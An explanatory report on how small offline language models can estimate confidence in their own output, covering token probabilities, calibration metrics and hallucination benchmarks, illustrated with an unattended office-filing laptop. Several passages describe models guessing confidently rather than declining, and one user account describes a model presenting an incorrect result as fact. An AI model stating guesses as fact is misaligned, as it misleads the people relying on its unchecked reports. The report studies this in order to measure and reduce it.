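# How a small offline language model can tell when to distrust its own output, and whether its quality holds between human checks

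## What is an offline AI system, and what can it check by itself?

An offline AI system runs a language model on a local machine, such as a phone, a laptop or a private server, without a network connection. The model writes text one piece at a time, using a large set of numbers, called parameters, that were fixed during training. Suppose a model with 4 billion parameters runs on a laptop in a small office while the owner is away for a week. Each morning a colleague scans the post into the laptop, and the model picks a folder for each document and writes a two-sentence summary. Nobody reads the summaries until the owner comes back.

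Machines that can do this are now common. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola can run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. Apple's latest generation of models includes a 3-billion-parameter model for its own devices. The filing job is also realistic. The documentation for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, includes sample code that gives the model access to a desktop folder and asks it to tidy up. Good laptops can run larger models. Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, describes a demonstration in which researchers at Thinking Machines Lab took a MacBook on a flight, in airplane mode, and had a model of 26.4 billion parameters write a playable flight simulator in a few minutes.

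Researchers disagree about how large a "small" language model can be. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a word game around an on-device model, sets the limit at about 3 billion parameters. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts any model that performs well on consumer or mobile devices. In this report, "small model" means one with up to about 10 billion parameters, which covers most models under both definitions.

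The laptop is offline, with no access to a stronger remote model or live search, and unattended, meaning that no person reviews its output as it appears. A system can meet either condition without the other. If a traveller on a plane asks a phone for a translation and reads the reply, the system is offline but attended. A coding agent running in a data centre at night is unattended, but it can send a doubtful line to a bigger model.

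It is hard to tell whether a particular answer is wrong without a network to look it up on. If nobody is checking the output, it is also hard to tell whether the work as a whole is getting worse. For example, someone who glanced at the folders on Wednesday would notice that invoices had been going to the wrong place since Tuesday, even though each filing might have looked normal by itself.

### How the model produces text

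Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe generation as a loop. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Slides from Stanford University use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. Once the answer begins with "Charles", "Darwin" is the most probable next token.

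The probabilities start out as scores. Write $z_w$ for the score of token $w$. In the form that the University of Washington teaches in its introductory AI course, the probability is

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Say the model has to name a folder and only three candidates matter, with scores of 2 for Bills, 1 for Advertising and 0 for Banking. At a temperature of 1 they get 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, Bills rises to 87%; at 2 it falls to 51%. Low temperatures move probability towards likely tokens and high ones towards rare tokens, and Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, warn of repetitive text at one extreme and incoherent text at the other. For Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen recommends values between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on the task. A system can also skip the draw and always take the top token, which researchers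 call greedy decoding.

At a temperature of 1, the laptop has a one in three chance of putting the same letter somewhere other than Bills, so a second run can disagree with the first. The 67% depends partly on the temperature setting, although the order of the candidates doesn't. It is the probability of a piece of text, given the preceding text and the model's trained parameters, not the probability that Bills is the correct folder. Whether it also predicts correct filing has to be measured.

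Qwen3.5-4B computes these scores using 32 layers, each of which outputs a list of 2,560 numbers for every token in the text. These lists are called hidden states. The model then compares the final list with a stored list for each of 248,320 vocabulary entries, and each comparison gives one score. Very different hidden states can produce the same 67% for Bills, so the hidden states may contain information about an answer that its probability does not.

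### What the laptop can observe

The laptop has access to the probability of every token the model writes and, if the software exposes them, the hidden states too. It can also run the same question several times and compare the answers, because the workload leaves enough time. Google's *Gemma 4* documentation reports that E4B, a model of about the same size, reads 1,202 tokens a second and writes 25 on a Windows laptop with an Intel Lunar Lake chip. At that rate, reading a 2,000-token letter and writing a 100-token answer takes under six seconds. For an office with forty documents a day, generating ten answers to each would take about forty minutes. Long reasoning before each answer, which is the default for Qwen3.5-4B, would multiply that time.

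The system can also check its output against the files it holds. If a summary gives an amount due of €412, a search of the scanned text shows whether "412" occurs in it, and last month's bill from the same supplier shows whether the amount is unusual. Ordinary programs can add up the lines of an invoice or test whether 31 June is a date. They can also check the format of an answer. *Less Is More* reports that a small model that should return JSON, a standard format for structured data, may wrap it in stray formatting marks, translate the field names, or break off halfway. A format check catches all of these errors, but it misses wrong values in valid JSON, which the same models also return.

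An offline system can use the computer's clock to estimate how old its model's information is. Google DeepMind gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemma 4's training data, so on a laptop whose clock reads December 2026, anything the model produces from memory about tax rates or postal charges is almost two years old. Google DeepMind also warns that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may state things that are wrong or out of date.

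Any test that uses only these materials is a self-check. The laptop has no answer key, and no judge more capable than the model that did the filing. The model can reread its own work, but it does so with the same parameters that produced any mistakes.

### Ten answers, worked through

A confidence signal is a number the system computes for an answer, and it should be higher when the answer is right. It might be a token probability, a percentage the model writes out, or the share of repeated answers that agree. The table shows ten invented filings, seven of them right, with two signals for each. The varied signal changes from document to document, and the flat signal is always 0.70.

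| | Document | Filed under | Result | Varied signal | Flat signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity bill | Bills | right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | Bank statement | Banking | right | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Dentist's letter | Health | right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Payment reminder | Advertising | wrong | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5 | Train tickets | Travel | right | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 6 | School newsletter | School | right | 0.80 | 0.70 |
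| 7 | Insurance renewal | Insurance | right | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | Tax office query | Banking | wrong | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 9 | Warranty card | Purchases | right | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | Contract amendment | Bills | wrong | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The usual measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) writes it as

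$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

with $c^{+}$ for the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ for that of the wrong one, so that a tie counts as half. Seven right and three wrong filings make 21 pairs. The contract amendment, at 0.50, sits below all seven right filings and contributes 7. The tax query is below six and ties with the warranty card, which makes 6.5. The payment reminder, at 0.90, is below only two and ties with one, for 2.5. The total is 16 out of 21, an AUROC of 0.76. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Under the flat signal every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

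Calibration is a different property. A signal is calibrated if its numbers match reality, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose we split the varied signal's ten answers into three groups by confidence. The top four confidences add up to 3.7, so a calibrated signal would have 3.7 right answers in that group, but only 3 are right. The next three add up to 2.3, and 3 are right. The last three add up to 1.7, and 1 is right. Each group is off by 0.7 of an answer, which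 makes 2.1 over ten answers, or an ECE of 0.21. The flat signal puts all ten answers into one group with a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its ECE is zero.

ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. With all ten answers in one group, the varied signal's ECE would be only 0.07. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses ten groups of equal width, while other studies use groups with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

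Coverage and risk measure the effect of holding answers back. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that the system answers and risk as the error rate among those answers. With no threshold, the laptop files all ten documents, so coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. If it files only documents with a varied signal of at least 0.65, it files seven and gets one wrong, which gives 70% coverage and 14% risk. A stricter threshold of 0.85 lets four through, and risk rises to 25% because the misfiled payment reminder is among them. The flat signal can't separate the documents, because a threshold of 0.70 or lower lets all ten through and any higher threshold stops them all.

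### Calibrated and useless

A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has a perfect ECE, but this flat signal can't show the laptop's owner which three documents to pull out. *Beyond ECE* (2026) compares this case with its opposite, a signal that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, which also has an ECE of zero.

Real systems come close to the flat case, especially after recalibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. In the African languages, the models' token probabilities were badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.43. Grimbly then adjusted the confidences with a rising curve, fitted separately for each model and language on half of the questions. The ECE on the other half fell to about 0.05.

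The repair made no practical difference. Grimbly measured the share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. That share was 7.6% before the repair and about the same afterward, though a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 51%. A curve that always rises can't change the order of the answers, and that order determines which ones are accepted. For confidence that the models stated in words, the same repair reduced ECE to 0.04 but left AUROC near chance.

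The temperature formula can also improve ECE without better separating right answers from wrong ones. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found this with several calibration methods, whose temperatures settled mostly between 5 and 10 and pulled every confidence down towards the average accuracy. Training can have the same effect. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for well-calibrated statements of confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted probability among the few confidence values it used most.

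A model's confidence can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated, which is easier to fix. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested models including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, and found that their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well even though their ECE was high. Applying an increasing function to the confidence values can correct their calibration, but it can't fix a poor ranking. AUROC is therefore the figure to look at first for picking out errors. ECE matters when someone wants to read a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

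Even then, a low overall ECE can hide poor calibration on one kind of input. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.045 for one model across a set of Portuguese requests, but 0.312 on those in the date-and-time category. This could happen on the laptop if the week's post were half invoices and half contracts, and the model filed 90% of the invoices correctly but only 50% of the contracts. A confidence of 0.70 on every document would match the model's overall accuracy, but it would be 20 points too low for the invoices and 20 points too high for the contracts.

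All of these measures except coverage need somebody to mark the answers right or wrong. The laptop can count the documents it has held back, but it can't calculate its AUROC, ECE or risk while the owner is away. The owner has to measure those beforehand, on documents that a person has already filed. Ten documents are far too few, because one answer can change the result so much. If the model had put the payment reminder in the right folder, the varied signal's AUROC would have been 0.97 instead of 0.76.

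## Do small models hallucinate more than large ones?

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that the material given to the model doesn't support. If the owner asks the laptop when a supplier was founded, the model has to answer from memory and may give the wrong year. If it summarises the supplier's letter, it might write €421 instead of €412 even with the text in front of it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the wrong year an extrinsic hallucination and the wrong amount an intrinsic one.

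Small models usually give more wrong answers from memory than large ones, mainly because they have stored fewer facts. But size doesn't reliably predict how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and the evidence on summaries shows no clear pattern by size.

### Answers from memory

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 hard factual questions that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, and "24.8" is graded as right and "25" as partly right. The model has no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

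Let $c$ be the number of right answers, $p$ the partly right ones, $i$ the wrong ones and $a$ the questions the model declines. The test reports

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so it leaves out every question the model got right. The share of all questions answered wrongly, by contrast, also depends on how much the model knows.

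In the Qwen3.5 family, the index rises with size. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured −57 for the 4-billion-parameter model and −56 for the 9-billion one. The company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports −42 for the 27-billion model and −30 for the 397-billion one. All four would have scored higher by declining every question, which gives an index of 0. The 4-billion model answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 80%, so it answered about 70 of every 100 questions wrongly.

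The hallucination rate doesn't follow size in the same way. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the test in October 2026. On its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and an index of 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it doesn't get fully right, and this share is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 models have the two lowest rates, both 4%. The third lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI.

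Smaller differences can reverse the order of two models. Liquid AI ran the original test on several models that can run locally when it launched LFM2.5-8B-A1B. The table uses Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* and copies of the model card from Interfaze and AlphaNeural. The wrong answers, the remainder and the last column are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates. All figures except the sizes are rounded percentages.

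| Model | Total parameters | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 7 | 79 | 14 | 85 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 8 | 59 | 33 | 64 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B | 14 | 76 | 9 | 89 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 17 | 69 | 14 | 83 | 80 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 8B | 7 | 86 | 7 | 93 | 92 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8B | 9 | 33 | 58 | 37 | 79 |

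Gemma 4 E2B has a lower hallucination rate than the 26-billion-parameter Gemma (85% against 89%), but it answers more of the questions wrongly (79% against 76%) because it gets half as many right. The middle-sized E4B does better than both on these two measures, so even within one family the hallucination rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with size.

These figures come from Liquid AI, which was comparing its own product with its rivals. The accuracy it reports for Qwen3.5-4B, 17.2%, is also more than four points higher than the figure from Artificial Analysis. A discrepancy of that size makes small gaps between models in the table unreliable, but it is too small to explain the gap between 37% and 93%.

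The questions are also much harder than most office work. Jackson and colleagues designed them so that only an expert would know the answers, and checked their difficulty using models from leading laboratories. A hallucination rate of 80% on these questions doesn't imply a similar error rate when the laptop sorts the post.

### Why models invent facts

A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, so it can only guess if it hasn't stored the date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

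Their explanation starts with a simpler task: deciding whether a statement is true. Let $V$ be a set of true statements and $E$ a set of plausible false ones. A test draws half its statements from error-free training text and half uniformly from $E$. The model serves as the judge, accepting a statement if the model's probability of writing it is above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the judge's error rate and $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model writes something false, then

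$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a false statement, which happens when the model writes that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice the statement's $1/(2|E|)$ share of the test. It can also reject a true statement, which happens when the model gives that statement a low probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements the same total probability that they have in the training text. True statements can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, so the rest goes to false ones. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from calibration at this one cutoff. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to keep $\delta$ small.

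For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on how many of them appear only once in training. With $N$ training examples, of which a share $sr$ are one-offs, and at least $|E_c|$ wrong answers to each question, the bound is, with 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose a model is trained on ten million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them are one-offs. The second term is about 0.5 percentage points because each question has 364 wrong answers, and the third is about 4.2. Subtracting both from 20% shows that a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 15% of birthdays wrong. One-offs matter because their share estimates how often the next question will be about someone who never appeared in training, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. For such a person, the model can only spread its probability across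 the possible dates.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it can't explain why small models do worse. Kalai and colleagues treat poor models as a separate cause of errors. Their example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence, so it is wrong at least half the time. Similarly, a small model can lack the capacity to store a fact that a larger one reproduces. Artificial Analysis observes that recall improves with more parameters, and that models below 32 billion parameters can't close the gap by reasoning longer.

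The bound is limited as a prediction because it concerns models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. *Innovation* (2026) examines the original argument, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and finds that one of its bounds becomes vacuous when the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, so showing that a calibrated model must hallucinate does not establish how often it does.

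After pretraining, developers could train a model to decline questions, but most tests give them little reason to. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors.

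Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience deducts one point, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

### Can a small model know its limits more easily?

OpenAI argues that a small model can recognize when it can't answer a question. For example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to judge whether that is enough to answer. OpenAI also says that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

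LFM3-1.7B is very small, yet it declines most questions it can't answer. But small size alone doesn't produce this behaviour. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports that LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, an earlier and even smaller model from the same company, scored −83 on the AA-Omniscience index, which means it answered at least 83% of the questions wrongly. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E2B also guess on most of the questions they can't answer.

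Liquid AI's LFM2 and LFM2.5 make a better comparison because both have 8 billion parameters. The hallucination rate fell from 93% for LFM2 to 37% for LFM2.5, while accuracy rose slightly, so size can't explain the drop. Together AI, which hosts LFM2.5, attributes the drop to a reinforcement learning stage that encourages the model to decline questions it can't answer reliably. Liquid AI also extended pretraining and added reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that stage.

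LFM2 gave a right or wrong answer to 93% of the questions, and the newer LFM2.5 to 42%. If LFM2.5 had known no more than LFM2 and declined questions at random, its accuracy would have been 3.3%, down from LFM2's 7.3%, but it was 8.7%. Some of its right answers probably reflect new knowledge, but it must also have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

Even so, 79% of the answers it gives are wrong, about the same as for Qwen3.5-4B, which declines far less often. This is the risk defined in the laptop example, apart from partly right answers, and it matters most to someone reading the output. A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a low risk when a model can answer very few questions correctly. For example, a model that got 9% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of only 8% would answer about 7% of the questions wrongly, so about 7 of every 16 answers it gave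 would be wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong, because it gets far more questions right.

OpenAI's argument therefore works best for whole subjects that a model has learned nothing about. In English, a small model has learned a little about almost everything. The facts that a large model has learned well may be the ones that a small model has learned only partly, so the small model still has to assess each fact separately.

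### Summaries and other work from a supplied text

The argument about facts that appear once in the training data applies less to the laptop's filing, which depends more on the scanned letter than on rare facts. The amount due, for example, is in the letter's text. The model can still misread the amount, attach it to the wrong date or add something the sender never wrote.

The figures for this kind of error are older and cover fewer small models. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports results from an automatic judge that uses human-annotated examples to find unsupported claims. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 17.0%. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, had 16.4%, and Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, had 20.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6.3%, while the heavier Gemini 2.5 Pro had 6.7%. Among these models, then, a larger one isn't necessarily more faithful to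 its source. But 24 billion parameters is well above what most phones can run, and these results don't show how a model with 4 billion would do.

Some older evidence favors smaller models. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* points to a 7-billion-parameter model that had a low hallucination rate on an earlier leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells document search. Vectara has since replaced that test with a larger and harder one, so a low rate on the old version is weak evidence of how a model handles long or complicated documents. One user, writing under Liquid AI's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), describes LFM2.5-2.6B fetching data in the wrong format and presenting the incorrect result as fact.

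### Compressed models

A local model is often a compressed copy of the one its developer released. The compression, called quantisation, stores each parameter in fewer bits. A 31-billion-parameter model takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 16 gigabytes, plus some overhead, at 4 bits. Artificial Analysis notes that quantisation lets models of this size run on a MacBook.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software has to round the parameters, which changes the scores the model computes for each token. A small change won't affect the top choice if Bills scores 2.0 and Advertising scores 1.0, but it can send the letter to another folder if the scores are 2.00 and 1.95. Some of these changes turn right answers into wrong ones and others do the reverse, so a compressed model can keep its overall accuracy while making different mistakes.

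None of the results above compares a model with its own quantised copy, so they don't show how much quantisation adds to the hallucination rate. The effect may also vary with the quantisation method and the task. The owner should therefore test the exact file that will run on the laptop, along with any confidence signal, because quantisation alters the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

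## What do a model's word probabilities reveal about its errors?

The laptop already computes a probability for every token the model generates, so a confidence signal built from these probabilities needs almost no extra computation. On short factual questions, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters tend to assign higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, with AUROCs of roughly 0.65 to 0.9. But these probabilities also depend on an answer's phrasing and length, and on how the developers tuned and compressed the model.

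### From four tokens to one score

Suppose the model summarises a bill as "Payment due 14 March", and each word or number is one token. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$, the log-probability of token $t$, the sum and the average are

$$\ell_t = \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}), \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t, \qquad A = \frac{S}{n}$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean less likely tokens. With invented probabilities, the summary looks like this:

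| Token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| due | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 14 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| March | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Sum | | −1.36 |
| Average | | −0.34 |

Adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the model has an $e^{-1.36}$, or 26%, chance of writing exactly these four tokens. The average corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.34}$, or 71%, per token.

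Both scores use only the tokens that the model chose. Entropy also takes account of the alternatives at a position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P_t(w)\,\ln P_t(w)$$

If "14" has a probability of 0.50 and "17" has the other 0.50, the entropy is 0.69. If "17" and "11" have 0.25 each instead, the entropy rises to 1.04, although the log-probability of "14" hasn't changed. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) lists several ways to reduce a whole answer to one number, including the average entropy, the highest entropy at any position and the lowest probability of any top-ranked token. In this summary, the last two would both come from the date, while the average would also include three less important tokens. According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), researchers have hardly studied how average entropy behaves in models below 4 billion parameters.

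### Wording

The model's doubt about "Payment" is harmless, because "Amount due 14 March" would be just as good. Its doubt about "14" could make the owner pay late. The sum treats the two alike. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, illustrate the problem with the capital of France, which a model might give as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the fact is the total over all its wordings:

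$$P(\text{fact} \mid x) = \sum_{z \,\text{states the fact}} P(z \mid x)$$

This sentence has a probability of only 26%, but the model would give 14 March as the due date 43% of the time if the probabilities for the rest of the summary were the same after every opening it might choose. The laptop can't list every wording, so it would have to generate several answers to estimate how often the model gives that date.

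Filing avoids most of this difficulty because each folder has one name, but some probability can still go to other openings, such as "The document belongs in". For multiple-choice tests, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a version of token confidence that counts only the valid answer letters. In the same way, if Bills has 40%, Banking 10% and the word "The" 50%, the laptop can ignore "The" and give Bills a confidence of 80%.

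### Length

Every extra token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1, so the sum penalises long answers even when the extra words are safe. If the model adds ten words to the summary, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole text drops from 26% to 15%. The average rises instead, and the typical probability per token goes from 71% to 87%. Both measures change even though the date is as doubtful as before.

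*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found both effects in Llama 3.1 8B's outputs on translation, summaries and maths problems. Longer outputs looked less certain by the sum, but more certain by the average and by mean entropy. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so for that task these trends were measurement error.

The way a model splits words into tokens also distorts its average probability. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a tokenizer cuts "only" into two tokens but leaves "even" whole. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.4 and is sure of "ly" once it has written "on", the average per token is 63% for "only" and 40% for "even". Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) that the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first in five models, including Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-8B. Punctuation and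 digits also scored higher than ordinary words, so a summary full of amounts and dates can look safer than plain prose. Leaving out the later pieces of words didn't reliably improve the signal.

Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by fitting a straight line to the uncertainty scores and lengths of earlier outputs, then subtracting the score the line predicts from the actual score. For translation this needs no answer key, so the laptop could do it unattended. For summaries the correction needs graded examples, because summary quality rose slightly with length and the correction has to keep that part of the trend.

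In maths, the length of a solution is a useful warning of error. *TokUR* (2025) reports that log-probability was worse at finding wrong solutions when divided by length, and that length alone was a competitive signal. Harder problems need more steps, and more steps leave more room for mistakes.

Some published AUROCs for these signals are too high because the grading is also biased by length. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven automatic ways of marking answers as right or wrong. Methods that count overlapping words tend to favour short answers. A "confidence signal" that measured only answer length did well under those methods but came last when the markers were language models, which agreed better with human judges.

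### Log-probability against a trained router

A router is a program that decides whether a local model should answer a question or pass it to a larger model. One way to build a router is to train a classifier on questions the local model has already got right or wrong. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested whether such a classifier improves on the average log-probability of the local model's answer by enough to justify the training.

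Nguyen tested three models on two question sets. Each model answered between 931 and 999 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each, and 500 questions from TriviaQA, which call for short free-form answers. The trained router was a simple classifier that took a numerical representation of the question as input and had learned from 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions per model. The table gives the AUROCs.

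| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Trained router, MMLU-Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Log-probability, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Trained router, TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

On MMLU-Pro the two methods were about equal, and the difference was statistically clear only for Qwen. On TriviaQA, which it hadn't been trained on, the router did little better than guessing. Nguyen argues that the router had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question were easy, and that this didn't help with other kinds of question. Log-probability measures the model's own answer, so it doesn't depend on a training set.

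This is good news for the laptop, because the post it handles resembles neither test. But both tests use factual questions, and Nguyen didn't test summaries or filing. The figures are also uncertain by about 0.05, because a language model graded many of the answers and a second model graded 13% of a sample differently.

The signal took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds because the model has to write its answer first. The trained router took less than a millisecond, and asking the model beforehand whether it was confident took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds. The delay matters when a system discards the local answer and calls a larger model, but not on the laptop, which has to write the answer anyway.

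Combining signals gave worse results. When Nguyen averaged all the signals equally, the AUROC for Qwen fell from 0.714 to 0.523. Averaging just log-probability and the model's stated confidence gave 0.634. The losses on Llama and Mistral were smaller, at most 0.035. An equal average gives a useless signal as much weight as a good one, and one of Nguyen's signals did worse than chance. It measured how closely a question matched a stored collection of knowledge, and its AUROC was about 0.42 because the harder subjects happened to have closer matches.

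### How much the ranking gains

Nguyen then tested the signal for its intended use, choosing which questions to send to a cloud model. The three local models averaged 35.8% on MMLU-Pro, and the cloud model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 78.7%. Sending Claude the 20% of questions with the lowest confidence raised overall accuracy to 45.3%.

That looks like a large gain for a free signal, but sending any questions to a much better model would help. If the system escalates a random share $k$ of the questions, its expected accuracy is

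$$(1-k)\times 35.8\% + k \times 78.7\%$$

The table compares Nguyen's results with this formula.

| Share escalated | Least confident first | Random choice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 4.0 |

At 20%, the ranking accounts for less than one point of the 9.5-point gain. At 60%, it accounts for 3.6 points of the 29.3-point gain. The rest comes from access to Claude, which the offline laptop doesn't have.

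Log-probability could still be useful offline despite the small difference. Questions that are hard for the small model are probably hard for Claude too, so escalating them brings in fewer right answers than escalating random questions would. A system that withholds answers instead doesn't have this problem. Its performance depends on the error rate among the answers it does give, which Nguyen's escalation figures don't show directly.

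A confidence signal can't make up for a model that is wrong on most of its questions. The laptop model answered 35.8% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. If it held back 20% of its answers and every one of those was wrong, 35.8 correct answers would remain out of every 80, or about 45%. The result is better on easier work. If the model got seven of ten filings right, holding back two of the three wrong ones would leave seven right out of eight.

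### The first token of an answer

For a short factual answer, one token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, took the first token that carries any content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They rescaled the 100 most probable candidates at that position so that their probabilities add up to 1, computed the entropy $H$, and defined

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

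The score $\varphi$ is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. With probabilities of 67% for Bills, 24% for Advertising and 9% for Banking, the entropy is 0.83 and $\varphi$ is 0.82, but this doesn't mean the model has an 82% chance of being right.

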